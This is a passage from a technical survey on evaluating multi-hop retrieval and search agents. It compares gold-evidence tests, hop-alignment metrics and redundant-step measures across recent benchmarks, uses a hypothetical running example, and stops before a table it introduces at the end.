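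Memory is an unlikely explanation here. Yu and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on each question with each gold clip removed in turn, and kept the question only if GPT-5 reported insufficient evidence every time. This check removed 46% of the questions that reached it.

### Finding evidence and using it

The accuracy a model loses by searching badly equals the improvement a better search would bring only if the model can use evidence it finds during a long search as effectively as evidence it is given.

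*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) tests this with WebDetective, a benchmark of 200 questions whose wording does not reveal the chain of entities leading to the answer. For example, the chain for "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" goes from Kane to his brother, then to his brother's stepmother, and then to her husband, Graham Cornes. The agent searches an altered copy of Wikipedia in which each entity on the chain stays hidden until the agent visits the page before it. The researchers then count the agent as having sufficient knowledge to answer if it visited the evidence for every hop, if it can supply the missing facts from memory when asked directly ("Kane Cornes has brother ___"), or if a language model can answer the question from the other pages the agent visited.

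GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 79.0% of the questions but answered 50.5% correctly, so it failed on at least 28.5% of the questions despite having what it needed. For Qwen3-235B-Think, the figures were 72.5% and 21.5%, so the share was at least 51%. The researchers had used Qwen3-235B to select the questions, keeping only those it answered correctly with the full evidence chain and failed when any piece was missing. Qwen3-235B's accuracy with gold evidence was therefore 100% by construction, but a thinking version of the same model answered only 21.5% correctly when it had to search.

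A model can also answer correctly without a complete chain. GPT-OSS-120B had sufficient knowledge for 16.0% of the questions but answered 24.0% correctly, so at least a third of its correct answers came this way.

To find out why models failed despite having sufficient knowledge, the researchers asked the question again and supplied only the gold-chain evidence that the model had visited. If the model then answered correctly, the clutter of the search had probably led it astray. If it still failed, they called this forgetting, because the model did not use facts that it had recalled when asked about them separately. GPT-5 was led astray in 32.9% of cases and forgot in 17.7%. Across all the models, forgetting was more common by about 10 percentage points. The paper's formulas divide by the failed cases only, which would make the two rates add up to 100%, but the reported rates fit dividing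 by all cases with sufficient knowledge. A standard gold-evidence test would hide both problems, since it removes the clutter and leaves no gaps to fill from memory.

Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, found a similar effect of clutter. Their system collects paragraphs, sets aside the notes and conclusions it wrote while searching, and answers afresh from the question and the source text. They tested it on HotpotQA questions with a search over 5.23 million paragraphs. With the same paragraphs available for both answers, the fresh answer scored 21.20 F1 points higher than the one submitted during the search with GPT-4.1 Mini, and 6.88 points higher with Haiku 4.5, both 2025 models. Some of the gain may come from runs that used up their turns before submitting anything, because the system produces a fresh answer for those too.

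Diehl and Lim also supplied missing evidence directly, in a separate evaluation on the paragraphs that come with HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. In this evaluation, 1,248 of the system's answers failed exact match after it had missed at least one gold paragraph. When the researchers added the missing paragraphs and repeated the final step, 26.84% of the new answers matched exactly, compared with 1.36% without the added paragraphs. The evidence helped a lot, but nearly three quarters of the answers still failed, although exact match will have rejected some that were right.

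### When a system recovers the evidence itself

In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved the search without supplying any gold evidence. Their system, ExecutionRAG, gives an existing agent, A-RAG, a checklist of unanswered sub-questions. The agent searches for an open item, ticks it off when it judges the evidence sufficient, and answers when no items are open. The retriever, documents and model (GPT-4o-mini, from 2024) stayed the same. One example question asks who married the publisher of the newspaper *The North Star*. A-RAG searched for the wife of William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper. With the checklist, the agent kept to the publisher, Frederick Douglass, and found the answer.

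Wei and colleagues assigned one cause to every wrong answer on 1,000 MuSiQue questions:

| Cause of the wrong answer | A-RAG | ExecutionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error, including premature answers | 52 | 138 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 |
| Disagreement between the two answer scores | 81 | 91 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

Failures from missing evidence fell by 148, but total failures fell by only 18 because reasoning errors and abstentions rose. Wei and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moved from finding the evidence to checking whether it is sufficient. These counts come from a separate pass; in the main results, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.2%.

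The labels exaggerate this shift. If ExecutionRAG marks a checklist item complete too early and answers without a necessary passage, the mistake counts as a reasoning error. A-RAG has no checklist, so the same mistake counts as missing evidence. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry. If all 138 reasoning errors were of this kind, 372 of ExecutionRAG's failures would count as missing evidence under A-RAG's rule, a fall of only 10 from 382. The true fall is between 10 and 148. The small change in the total does not depend on these labels, so it is the more reliable result.

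### Supplying the earlier answers

Researchers can also supply the correct answers to earlier hops instead of documents. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this with 967 four-hop, multiple-choice questions that models answer from memory. One question asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of different three-person committees that seven people can form. The answers to the four hops are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

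Gu and colleagues asked the sub-questions in order, once with the correct earlier answers filled in and once with the model's own. Without step-by-step reasoning, models got the fourth and last hop wrong 33.0% of the time with their own earlier answers and 28.3% of the time with the correct ones. Earlier mistakes therefore account for only about a seventh of the errors at the last hop, and most come from answering the last sub-question itself.

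A gold condition that includes the chain of sub-questions also helps the model by doing some of the work of combining the steps. GPT-5.4 answered the last sub-question correctly 66.1% of the time but the full question only 49.2% of the time, although the two have the same answer. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap, to 79.6% against 70.8%. Without it, models answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time even when they got all four sub-questions right separately.

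### Does a high score mean sound reasoning?

A high score with gold evidence shows that a model can produce the right answer when it does not have to find the evidence itself, but not that it combined the facts. When the prompt contains only P1, P2 and P3, Leeds is the only city to choose. If P5 is added, the model has to decide between Leeds and Bristol.

The effect of such distractors varies. Diehl and Lim compared their system, which reads a selection of the paragraphs supplied with a question, with a single model call that reads all of them. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, reading all the paragraphs lowered answer F1 by 5.60 points with Haiku 4.5 and 6.23 with GPT-4.1 Mini, even though the full set always includes the gold evidence. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, reading them all raised F1 by 3.08 points. The other three comparisons were inconclusive.

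The way evidence is presented can greatly affect accuracy. On *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, a retrieval system was right only 20.6% of the time even when it had retrieved every gold entry. A model with all the entries in its prompt averaged 14.8%, compared with 54.2% when it received the information in a structured form. If researchers reorganize the gold evidence before supplying it, the accuracy they measure may reflect that reorganization.

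A model can also answer correctly from memory instead of using the supplied evidence. In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini with no documents correctly answered 34.2% of the HotpotQA questions, 28.6% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 10.1% of the MuSiQue questions. It would probably get most of these right with the gold evidence too, whether or not it read the passages. Subtracting the no-retrieval score only corrects for questions that a model can answer entirely from memory. A model that remembers an intermediate fact, as in trace A, might fail with no documents and succeed with the gold evidence without using P2. To detect that, researchers have to remove or change P2.

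A low score is easier to interpret. If a model fails when given the gold evidence, and the labels and answer scoring are sound, better search alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

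## Hop alignment

Hop alignment measures how well the steps of a model's trace match the hops of the gold chain, one by one, when the model has to find its own way through the hops instead of receiving the gold evidence. Few evaluations measure this. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey from November 2026, finds that researchers still judge search agents mainly by their final answers, and that step-level tests appear mostly in papers about evaluation itself.

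Models with nearly the same accuracy can reach their answers differently. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon et al., 2026) gave agents 1,011 multiple-choice questions about scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored within one point of each other, but Opus retrieved more and Sonnet was better at combining what it found.

### What can be aligned

A full gold chain records four things about each hop that a step can match: its sub-question, its evidence, its intermediate answer and its place in the order. The two traces from the running example compare with the gold chain as follows:

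| What is compared | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions | All 3 hops, one of them twice | All 3 hops |
| Evidence | 2 of 3 hops | All 3 hops |
| Intermediate answers | All 3 hops | All 3 hops |
| Order | Same as the gold chain | Same as the gold chain |

Trace A is missing only the passage about Ellin's employer, because the model supplied that fact from memory. It gets a full score on a measure that compares intermediate answers, but not on one that compares evidence. Trace B matches the gold chain on all four, although its final answer is wrong.

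### Hit per step and rollout deviation

Ning and colleagues align evidence. They define two scores for MC-Search:

- hit per step = gold hops whose evidence the model retrieved / all gold hops
- rollout deviation = |steps in the trace − gold hops|

Retrieving the same evidence twice counts as one hit. In trace A, the model retrieved the evidence for hops 1 and 3, so hit per step is 2/3. The trace has four steps and the gold chain has three hops, so rollout deviation is 1. Trace B has the best possible scores, with a hit per step of 1 and a rollout deviation of 0.

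If every hop has its own passage, hit per step equals evidence recall, so it doesn't depend on the order of the searches or on any extra ones. Rollout deviation does reflect extra searches, but only their number, so a model that made three useless searches on a three-hop question would have a deviation of 0.

Hit per step is harder to apply when two hops share their evidence. One MC-Search question asks which of two pavilions at Epcot, a Disney park, has a tall tower, and why that pavilion is historically significant. The gold chain has four hops, but hops 2 and 3 use the same photo of the Morocco pavilion. The printed formula counts pairs of matching steps, so retrieving the photo once would score for both hops, while one-to-one pairing would give credit for only one. Hop 3 only compares two photos from earlier hops. A model that makes the comparison without another search has a deviation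 of 1, even though the search was unnecessary.

### Matching steps to hops

Ning and colleagues also align the two chains with maximum-weight bipartite matching. The algorithm pairs steps of the trace with gold hops, using each step and each hop at most once, so that the total similarity of the paired evidence is as high as possible. Suppose the similarities for trace A are:

| | Hop 1 (P1) | Hop 2 (P2) | Hop 3 (P3) |
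|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: retrieves P1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Step 2: retrieves P4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Step 3: retrieves P3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Step 4: retrieves P3 again | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The best pairing matches steps 1, 2 and 3 to hops 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 1.0 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.4. Step 4 could replace step 3, but it can't add to the total because hop 3 is already paired. Dividing the total by the three gold hops gives 0.8.

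This is higher than the hit per step of 0.67, and the whole difference comes from P4, the passage about the wrong Mara Ellin. P4 resembles P2 because both contain her name, but it has no information about the novelist's employer. Partial credit would be fair if the second search had returned another article that gave the employer in different words, but a similarity score alone can't distinguish that case from this one.

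Ning and colleagues tested a variant that helps somewhat, in which a passage counts as a hit only if its similarity to the gold evidence reaches a threshold. P4, with a similarity of 0.4, would earn no credit. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on text-only questions, hit per step was 21.59% with exact matching, 35.59% with a threshold of 0.95, and 41.26% with a threshold of 0.85. Ning and colleagues conclude that models often retrieve related evidence when they miss the exact passage. The scores don't show whether the related passages contain the necessary fact.

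In Ning and colleagues' results, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 added more hits than lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90, for both models they tested and all five types of question. These figures don't support their claim that the gains shrink near 0.85, from which they infer that the remaining misses come from poor planning.

Two older datasets came with their own alignment algorithms. For *R4C* (2020), Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui had annotators write out the facts behind the answers to about 4,600 HotpotQA questions. Their algorithm pairs a system's facts with the reference facts one to one and adds up the similarity of the pairs. Precision is this total divided by the number of system facts, and recall is the total divided by the number of reference facts. Trace A would have a precision of 2.4/4 = 0.6, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.69, so the repeated search lowers its score. Each question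 has three references from different annotators, and the score is based on the closest one.

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset of science questions whose gold explanations are trees in which facts combine into intermediate conclusions, which combine into the answer. The evaluation algorithm pairs each intermediate conclusion in a system's tree with the gold conclusion derived from the most similar set of facts, then scores the facts, steps and conclusions separately.

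### Results on MC-Search

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the MC-Search questions and their gold chains from clusters of related text and images. Each chain follows one of five patterns: text only, an image followed by text, text followed by an image, parallel branches of text and images, or several images to compare. Ning and colleagues cut about 21,000 candidates to 3,333, mainly by removing chains with redundant hops. They also checked that no unused item in the same topic cluster could answer a sub-question. The agent searches 784,473 documents and 389,750 images, and each search returns one result.

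The table covers the 1,306 image-first questions, the largest group. "Trained" marks models that Ning and colleagues fine-tuned on verified gold chains. All the models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Answer F1 | Hit per step (%) | Rollout deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.61 | 25.90 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.10 | 31.46 | 2.91 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 39.11 | 22.59 | 1.58 |
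| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.80 | 27.31 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 36.49 | 27.51 | 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.30 | 16.51 | 4.04 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, trained | 42.27 | 32.49 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 45.70 | 33.59 | 0.70 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest answer F1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o-Mini have a higher hit per step, with answer scores about ten points lower. The reversal is larger on text-only questions, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a hit per step of 29.64% and an answer F1 of 27.37, compared with 21.59% and 34.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rollout deviation is 3.14, compared with 1.07 for Gemini, so Claude probably made many extra searches, each of which was another chance to hit a gold passage.

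Comparisons that involve Gemini 2.5 Flash are less reliable because the paper gives two sets of figures for it. Its hit per step on the image-first questions is 31.46% in the main results but 25.03% in the threshold analysis, although exact matching there should give the same number. Flash beats Gemini 2.5 Pro only with the higher figure.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered better while retrieving less of the gold evidence. Memory alone does not explain this, since its F1 on these questions without retrieval was only 4.85. It may have remembered some of the intermediate facts or found them in other passages. The check for competing evidence covered only the same topic cluster, so a passage elsewhere in the collection could state the same fact and still receive no credit.

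Training on gold chains improved both open models. Ning and colleagues turned the chains into conversations in which the model generates a sub-question, processes the evidence and generates an explanation of its next step. Averaged over the five patterns, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 13.7 points in answer F1 and 16.0 points in hit per step, and its rollout deviation fell by 3.1. InternVL3.5-8B gained 12.0 points in hit per step but only 2.8 in answer F1. On text-only questions, its F1 rose by 3.63 points while its hit per step fell by 1.27.

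Some of the gain in alignment probably came just from the models learning to divide questions the way Gemini 2.5 Flash does. But the chains also became more complete. The share of InternVL3.5-8B's traces that a language model labelled as omitting a step fell from 86.15% to 73.66%.

Hit per step also depends on how many results each search returns. When Ning and colleagues raised the number from one to five, the trained Qwen model's hit per step on image-first questions rose from 33.59% to 41.79%, while its answer F1 rose only from 45.70 to 47.29. Hit-per-step scores are therefore hard to compare between systems that return different numbers of results.

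### Plan-aligned Stepwise Evaluation

In *Beyond the Answer*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) align sub-questions and intermediate answers, but not evidence. They used GPT-4o to write gold plans and intermediate answers for 8,394 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Each plan is a graph of sub-questions, with placeholders for answers not yet known.

Their method, Plan-aligned Stepwise Evaluation, begins with the sub-questions that depend on no earlier answer. It pairs a gold sub-question with the most similar one in the model's plan if their similarity is at least 0.7. It then moves along both plans to the next sub-questions, and stops where they no longer match. The scores are:

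- plan score = total similarity of the paired sub-questions / number of gold sub-questions
- step-answer score = total token F1 of the paired intermediate answers / number of gold sub-questions
- overall score = harmonic mean of the plan score and the step-answer score

One question asks how many campuses there are in the institution that the Desert Studies Center belongs to. The model's two sub-questions have similarities of 0.94 and 0.82 to the gold ones, so the plan score is 0.88. Its first answer, California State University, is right. Its second is 23 and the gold answer is 12, so the step-answer score is 0.5. The overall score is 2 × 0.88 × 0.5 / (0.88 + 0.5) = 0.64, where the final answer alone would score 0. (California State University had 23 campuses for many years, so the mistake is probably in the gold label.)

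Trace A would have a step-answer score of 1 if its sub-questions matched the gold plan, because all three intermediate answers are right. The repeated step does not lower the score, since the formulas divide by the number of gold sub-questions. Liu and colleagues also have a structural score, which falls with every sub-question or link that must be added or deleted to turn one plan into the other, but the overall score leaves it out.

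They applied the method to a retrieval system built on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, with GPT-4o writing the plans. They name two failures. In "fortuitous reasoning continuance", the model gets intermediate answers wrong but still reaches the right final answer. In "latent reasoning suspension", the chain has already gone wrong, and the model continues through the remaining steps to a wrong final answer. The table counts only questions where the model's plan fully matched the gold plan, but gives them as percentages of all test questions. "Wrong steps" means a step-answer score of 0.5 or less. In a bridge question, the answer to one hop leads to the next.

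| Question type | Right answer, right steps | Right answer, wrong steps | Wrong answer, wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, bridge | 27.8 | 2.2 | 25.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, bridge | 34.0 | 2.2 | 49.0 |
| MuSiQue, bridge | 20.8 | 1.6 | 40.4 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 38.0 | 26.4 | 10.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, comparison | 30.8 | 29.8 | 19.2 |

In the table, 41% of correct answers to HotpotQA's comparison questions and 49% of those to 2WikiMultiHopQA's followed wrong steps, compared with only about 7% for the bridge questions. A model can get two birth dates wrong and still put them in the right order, and a comparison often has only two possible answers. The 2WikiMultiHopQA figure is more trustworthy because human scores for the intermediate answers were within 1 point of the automatic scores on that dataset, but 13 points higher on HotpotQA. One reason for the larger gap is that token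 F1 gives "McComb" only partial credit when the label is "McComb, Mississippi".

Answer scores can also fail to reflect a large improvement in the intermediate steps. On questions about which of two people lived longer, adding retrieval raised the overall alignment score from 11.9 to 76.1 because the system found the right dates, but answer F1 rose only from 50.4 to 56.8. When Liu and colleagues let the model reason step by step before answering, answer F1 reached 69.9, although the intermediate answers were the same.

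### Finding the hop that fails

*AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the hop where a model fails by asking shorter versions of the same question. Language models built most of the benchmark's 1,305 questions by adding one hop at a time, and people then checked them. One chain starts with the type of church established in Amherst, Victoria, by 1857 (Wesleyan). The two-hop question asks for the theological perspective associated with that church (Arminianism), the three-hop question for the theologian behind that perspective (Jacobus Arminius), and the four-hop question for the place where he gave his sermons on Romans (Amsterdam). A model that gets as far as Arminius but not Amsterdam has a depth of 3.

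On four-hop chains of this kind, GPT-5 reached an average depth of 2.40 and answered 39.3% of the full questions correctly, while GPT-4o reached 1.02 and answered 7.1% correctly. Depth indicates how long a chain a model can manage, but it doesn't show where a particular trace went wrong. Each version of the question is a separate run, so a model that answered the two-hop version may still make a mistake at the first hop of the longer one.

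You and colleagues also counted the steps in each trace. On the four-hop chains, GPT-5 averaged 4.48 steps when it was right and 8.25 when it was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.17 when it was right and 2.76 when it was wrong, so it tended to stop too early. They conclude that correct answers come from traces with about as many steps as the question has hops. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is weak for the weaker models, since DeepSeek-R1 answered only six of the 84 four-hop chain questions correctly. The three-hop results are also doubtful, because the paper gives all 13 models nearly identical step counts on chained and comparison questions, which suggests a copying error.

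You et al. read the failed traces and found that most errors began when the agent divided the question badly. One question involved the team that a UCLA kicker faced when he scored his sixth career game-winner. The agent instead planned to look up the first professional team he had faced, which was not part of the question, and the rest of its plan depended on that answer.

### The Alignment Score

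Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, compare how the steps in a chain relate to one another. For every pair of steps, a language-inference model estimates the probability that they stand in a relation of entailment, contradiction or neutrality. The entropy of these three probabilities measures how uncertain the model is about the relation:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The method lists the entropies for all pairs of steps in the model's chain, does the same for a reference chain, and scales each list so that it adds up to 1. It then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence D, which is 0 when the two lists are identical and at most 1. The Alignment Score is (1 − D) × 100.

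This score is a poor measure of whether the steps are right, because entropy depends on how certain the relation is, regardless of which relation it is. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.57 whether the 0.9 belongs to entailment or to contradiction. A chain whose steps contradict each other could therefore score the same as one whose steps follow from each other. The content of the steps affects the score only through these relations, so replacing Hartwell Instruments with another company throughout trace A would probably change the score very little.

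Wang and colleagues tested the Alignment Score on 1,024 multiple-choice science questions. The models answered without retrieval, and the prompt included a reference chain for them to imitate. Across eight models, the average score correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with results on three well-known benchmarks. But the score differs little between good and bad models. On three-hop questions, Falcon-7B was right 23% of the time, no better than guessing, and had an Alignment Score of 73.4. OpenAI's o1 was right 96% of the time and had an Alignment Score of 80.0.

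The Alignment Score is also weakly connected to accuracy when it is used to choose between several chains from the same model. Picking the chain with the highest score raised the average Alignment Score by 7.99 points over majority voting, but accuracy by only 0.57 points.

Wang and colleagues report that alignment peaks at two hops for most models, but they treat the one-hop scores as uninformative, so the fall from two hops to four is more meaningful than the rise from one to two. A one-hop chain has a single pair of steps, so its list contains one number, which scaling turns into 1. Under the printed formula, two such chains should always score 100, yet the reported averages are between 75 and 82. The code may handle chains of different lengths in a way the formula doesn't describe.

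### When there is more than one correct chain

Most of these methods compare a trace with a single gold chain, so they can penalize valid alternatives, as evidence F1 can. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score may be higher for some styles of reasoning than for others that are equally valid.

Parallel hops cause the fewest alignment problems. In the MuSiQue question about "McDonaldization", a solver can identify the restaurant chain or the country first. Neither hit per step nor bipartite matching depends on the order, and Plan-aligned Stepwise Evaluation can start from either sub-question. A method that matched steps to hops by position would penalize one of the two valid orders. In the main MC-Search results, all six untrained models had their lowest hit per step on questions with parallel text and image branches, but search order can't be the reason because hit per step ignores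 it.

Searches that merge several hops are a bigger problem. Suppose one search in the running example returns P1, P2 and P3. Hit per step is 1, because the model has all the evidence, but rollout deviation is 2. Bipartite matching can pair the single step with only one hop, so the score per gold hop is about 0.33. MC-Search avoids this conflict by returning one result per search, but many systems return more. In *SAG2*, most HotpotQA questions took a single call, so a two-hop gold chain would give them a deviation of 1 even though the searching was efficient.

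A model can also split a hop that the gold chain treats as one. Liu and colleagues give the example "Phoebe Ruguru created a 2014 film on a smartphone marketed by what company?" The gold chain has one sub-question for the phone she used (iPhone 4s) and another for the company that marketed it (Apple). The model's chain had three sub-questions, for the name of the film (*Saidia*), the phone and the company, and its answers were all correct. The scorer paired the first sub-question of each chain, which had a similarity of 0.78, and so compared "Saidia" with "iPhone 4s". The next pair had a similarity of only 0.45, so the matching stopped there. By the paper's formulas, this error-free chain gets a step-answer score of 0.

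Such mismatches are most common on complex questions. The scorer could match the whole plan for 95.8% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions but only 69.4% of MuSiQue questions. On MuSiQue, people also rated the model's plans 11.4 points higher than the automatic method did. A low alignment score on this dataset may mean only that the model divided the question differently.

A valid shorter route to the answer also lowers the scores. You et al. describe a HotpotQA question that asks for the White House Chief of Staff, born in 1950, who took office when Elaine Duke became Secretary of Homeland Security. The agent planned three searches. The first returned the article on Duke, which says that John F. Kelly became Chief of Staff at that time, so the agent answered correctly and stopped. Against a two-hop gold chain, this trace would have a hit per step of 1/2 and a rollout deviation of 1.

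One solution is to accept several reference chains, as R4C does, and another is to measure something that doesn't depend on the route. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* notes that AgenticRAGTracer allows more than one valid sequence of actions. This is true of its depth score, because that score uses only the answers to the shorter questions, but its step counts still compare every trace with a fixed number of hops.

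Benchmark designers can also try to rule out shorter routes in advance. You et al. kept a question only if removing any one of its supporting documents left a model unable to answer it. This prevents shortcuts within those documents, but an agent that searches all of Wikipedia may still find another page that covers two hops at once.

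## Redundant steps

In trace A, the model retrieves P3 twice. The second search does not change hit per step. Rollout deviation shows that the trace has one extra step, but not which one. Researchers can find unnecessary steps only by looking at what each step contributed.

### Repeated, irrelevant and removable steps

Papers use "redundant" for several kinds of step. A repeated step does again what an earlier step did. An irrelevant step produces nothing that bears on the question. A step is removable if the answer and all later steps would be the same without it. These kinds overlap, and a step's search can be redundant when its claim is not. In trace A:

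| Part of trace A | Repeated | Irrelevant | Removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | No | No | No |
| Step 2, search (returns P4) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Step 2, claim (Ellin's employer) | No | No | No |
| Step 3 | No | No | Only if step 4 stays |
| Step 4 | Yes | No | Yes |

The search in step 2 is removable because the model took the employer from memory, but step 3 needs the claim.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted such steps for six agents on BrowseComp-Plus. This benchmark has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which annotators marked those relevant to each question. A search is productive if it finds a marked document that the agent did not already have, redundant if the only marked documents it finds are ones the agent already had, and unproductive if it finds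 no marked documents. In trace A, steps 1 and 3 would be productive, step 2 unproductive and step 4 redundant. Depending on the agent, 6% to 23% of searches were productive, 20% to 29% redundant and 50% to 70% unproductive.

An agent can't know in advance which query will work, so an unproductive search isn't necessarily a mistake. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains agents on labelled steps, allows for this in its labelling instructions. A step is bad if it repeats a failed search, but good if it tries a meaningfully different search after a failure. However, a search is also bad if it returns irrelevant data, so a sensible second attempt that fails too could get either label.

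Agents rarely repeated a query in the runs that Liu, Zhu and colleagues studied. Near-identical consecutive queries made up 5.0% of moves for gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate agent, and at most 1.5% for each of the other five. Most redundant searches were therefore new queries that led back to known documents.

### The HAVE test

Ning and colleagues test whether a step is removable. Their procedure is called Hop-wise Attribution and Verification of Evidence (HAVE), and it begins with the utility of step t:

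utility(t) = answer F1 with all the evidence − answer F1 without the evidence from step t

Removing every step with low utility would discard some that are needed. In one example from the paper, the first hop identifies a building in a picture as Christ Church Cathedral, and the second looks up a fact about the cathedral. A model may be able to answer from the second hop's evidence alone, but finding that evidence requires the first hop's answer. HAVE therefore counts a step as redundant only if its utility is below a threshold and no entity in its answer appears in a later sub-question.

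Suppose a model receives P1, P2 and P3 from the running example, and answers "Leeds" whenever P3 is present because no other passage names a city. The gold chain then gives:

| Hop | Evidence removed | F1 after removal | Utility | Entity in a later sub-question | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | 1 | 0 | Mara Ellin | No |
| 2 | P2 | 1 | 0 | Hartwell Instruments | No |
| 3 | P3 | 0 | 1 | None | No |

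The entity check keeps the first two hops from being marked redundant, but it only matches names. If the chain began with an extra hop asking which botanist studied alpine mosses, the answer would be "Mara Ellin". That name appears in the later sub-question about the novelist's employer, so the check would not mark the useless hop as redundant.

HAVE also can't single out the repeated search in trace A. If the evidence is a list that contains P3 twice, removing either copy leaves the other, so steps 3 and 4 both look redundant. If the evidence is a set, as in the printed formula, the two copies count as one item, and removing it loses the answer, so neither step looks redundant.

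Utility also depends on the model. If the model already knows the answer, every piece of evidence has a utility of 0. Ning and colleagues reduced this problem by using more than one model. They used HAVE to clean their gold chains, not to score the models they evaluated. They first used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to remove every chain with more than two redundant hops, which left about 4,800 chains. Gemini 2.5 Pro then shortened and verified these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did a final check for redundant hops.

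### Essentiality

Another approach is to ask which statements lie on the route from the question to the answer. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, do this with LogicScore, which they apply to long answers in which a model explains its reasoning. A language model splits the explanation into propositions, each with two entities and a relation. The method starts at the reference answer and works backwards through propositions that share an entity until it reaches an entity in the question. It produces three scores:

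- Completeness is 1 if such a path exists and 0 otherwise.
- Essentiality is the number of propositions on the path divided by the number of all propositions, or 0 if there is no path.
- Determinateness is 1 if another model, given only the question and the explanation, reaches the short answer that the first model submitted, and 0 otherwise.

If the claims in trace A were the explanation, the path would run from Leeds to Hartwell Instruments, Mara Ellin and *The Tin Orchard*, and Completeness would be 1. Three of the four propositions are on the path, so Essentiality would be 0.75, or 1 if the splitting merged the repeated claim with the original. Trace B would score 1 on both measures, because the path starts from the reference answer and not from "Bristol". Its Determinateness would be 0, because a reader of the explanation would answer "Leeds". None of the three scores would show that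 trace A has no source for Ellin's employer.

A low Essentiality can mean that an answer is padded or that it has no complete path, and Yan and colleagues warn against reading it as a pure measure of redundancy. Their results allow a rough separation. Dividing average Essentiality by average Completeness gives the share of propositions on the path among only those answers that have one. These are the figures for some 2025 models on MuSiQue, in per cent, with the last column calculated from the other two:

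| Model | Completeness | Essentiality | Share on the path, where one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.21 | 38.98 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.32 | 6.92 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.94 | 35.25 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.11 | 27.27 | 45.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | 63.88 | 27.13 | 42.5 |

Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, has by far the lowest Essentiality because it rarely completes a path. Its complete answers contain less surplus material than those of Claude 4.5.

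An explanation that scores 0 can still be useful. Yan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini examine MuSiQue answers that lacked a complete path and count the propositions that made relevant, non-repeated progress. On average, these made up 76.20% of the propositions for Gemini 3 Pro, 50.81% for GPT-5.1 and 49.78% for Claude 4.5.

Essentiality also depends on the instructions. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-235B's score on MuSiQue rose from 23.24% to 35.25%, a difference about as large as that between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5. The method suits only questions whose hops form a single chain, so Yan and colleagues selected such questions. If a question compared two films, one path would cover only one film, and the facts about the other would look redundant.

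### When two passages each suffice

Tests that remove one item at a time fail when two items supply the same fact. Suppose the running example also has a passage P7, "Hartwell Instruments, founded in Leeds, makes barometers," and the model has retrieved both P3 and P7:

| Evidence supplied | Answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3, P7 | Leeds | 1 |
| P1, P2, P7 (P3 removed) | Leeds | 1 |
| P1, P2, P3 (P7 removed) | Leeds | 1 |
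| P1, P2 (both removed) | None | 0 |

P3 and P7 each have a utility of 0. They supply the last hop, so no later sub-question can depend on them. HAVE would therefore mark both as redundant, even though removing both loses the answer.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes this weakness for removal tests in general and points out that Shapley values avoid it. A Shapley value is an item's average contribution over every order in which the items could be added. With P1 and P2 held fixed, adding P3 first raises F1 from 0 to 1, and P7 then adds nothing. In the opposite order, P7 gets the credit, so P3 and P7 each have a value of 0.5. The drawback is that an exact calculation needs a result for every subset of the items, and ten passages have 1,024 subsets.

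Long documents often repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, give the example of a survey report in which 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The percentage appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34, but the benchmark's gold evidence includes only the first chart. For 19.5% of the questions in their main long-document sample, the document contained a full copy of a required fact outside the gold evidence.

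They then covered up parts of the documents and asked the questions again. The table includes only facts with at least one copy, and only questions that the model answered correctly with nothing covered.

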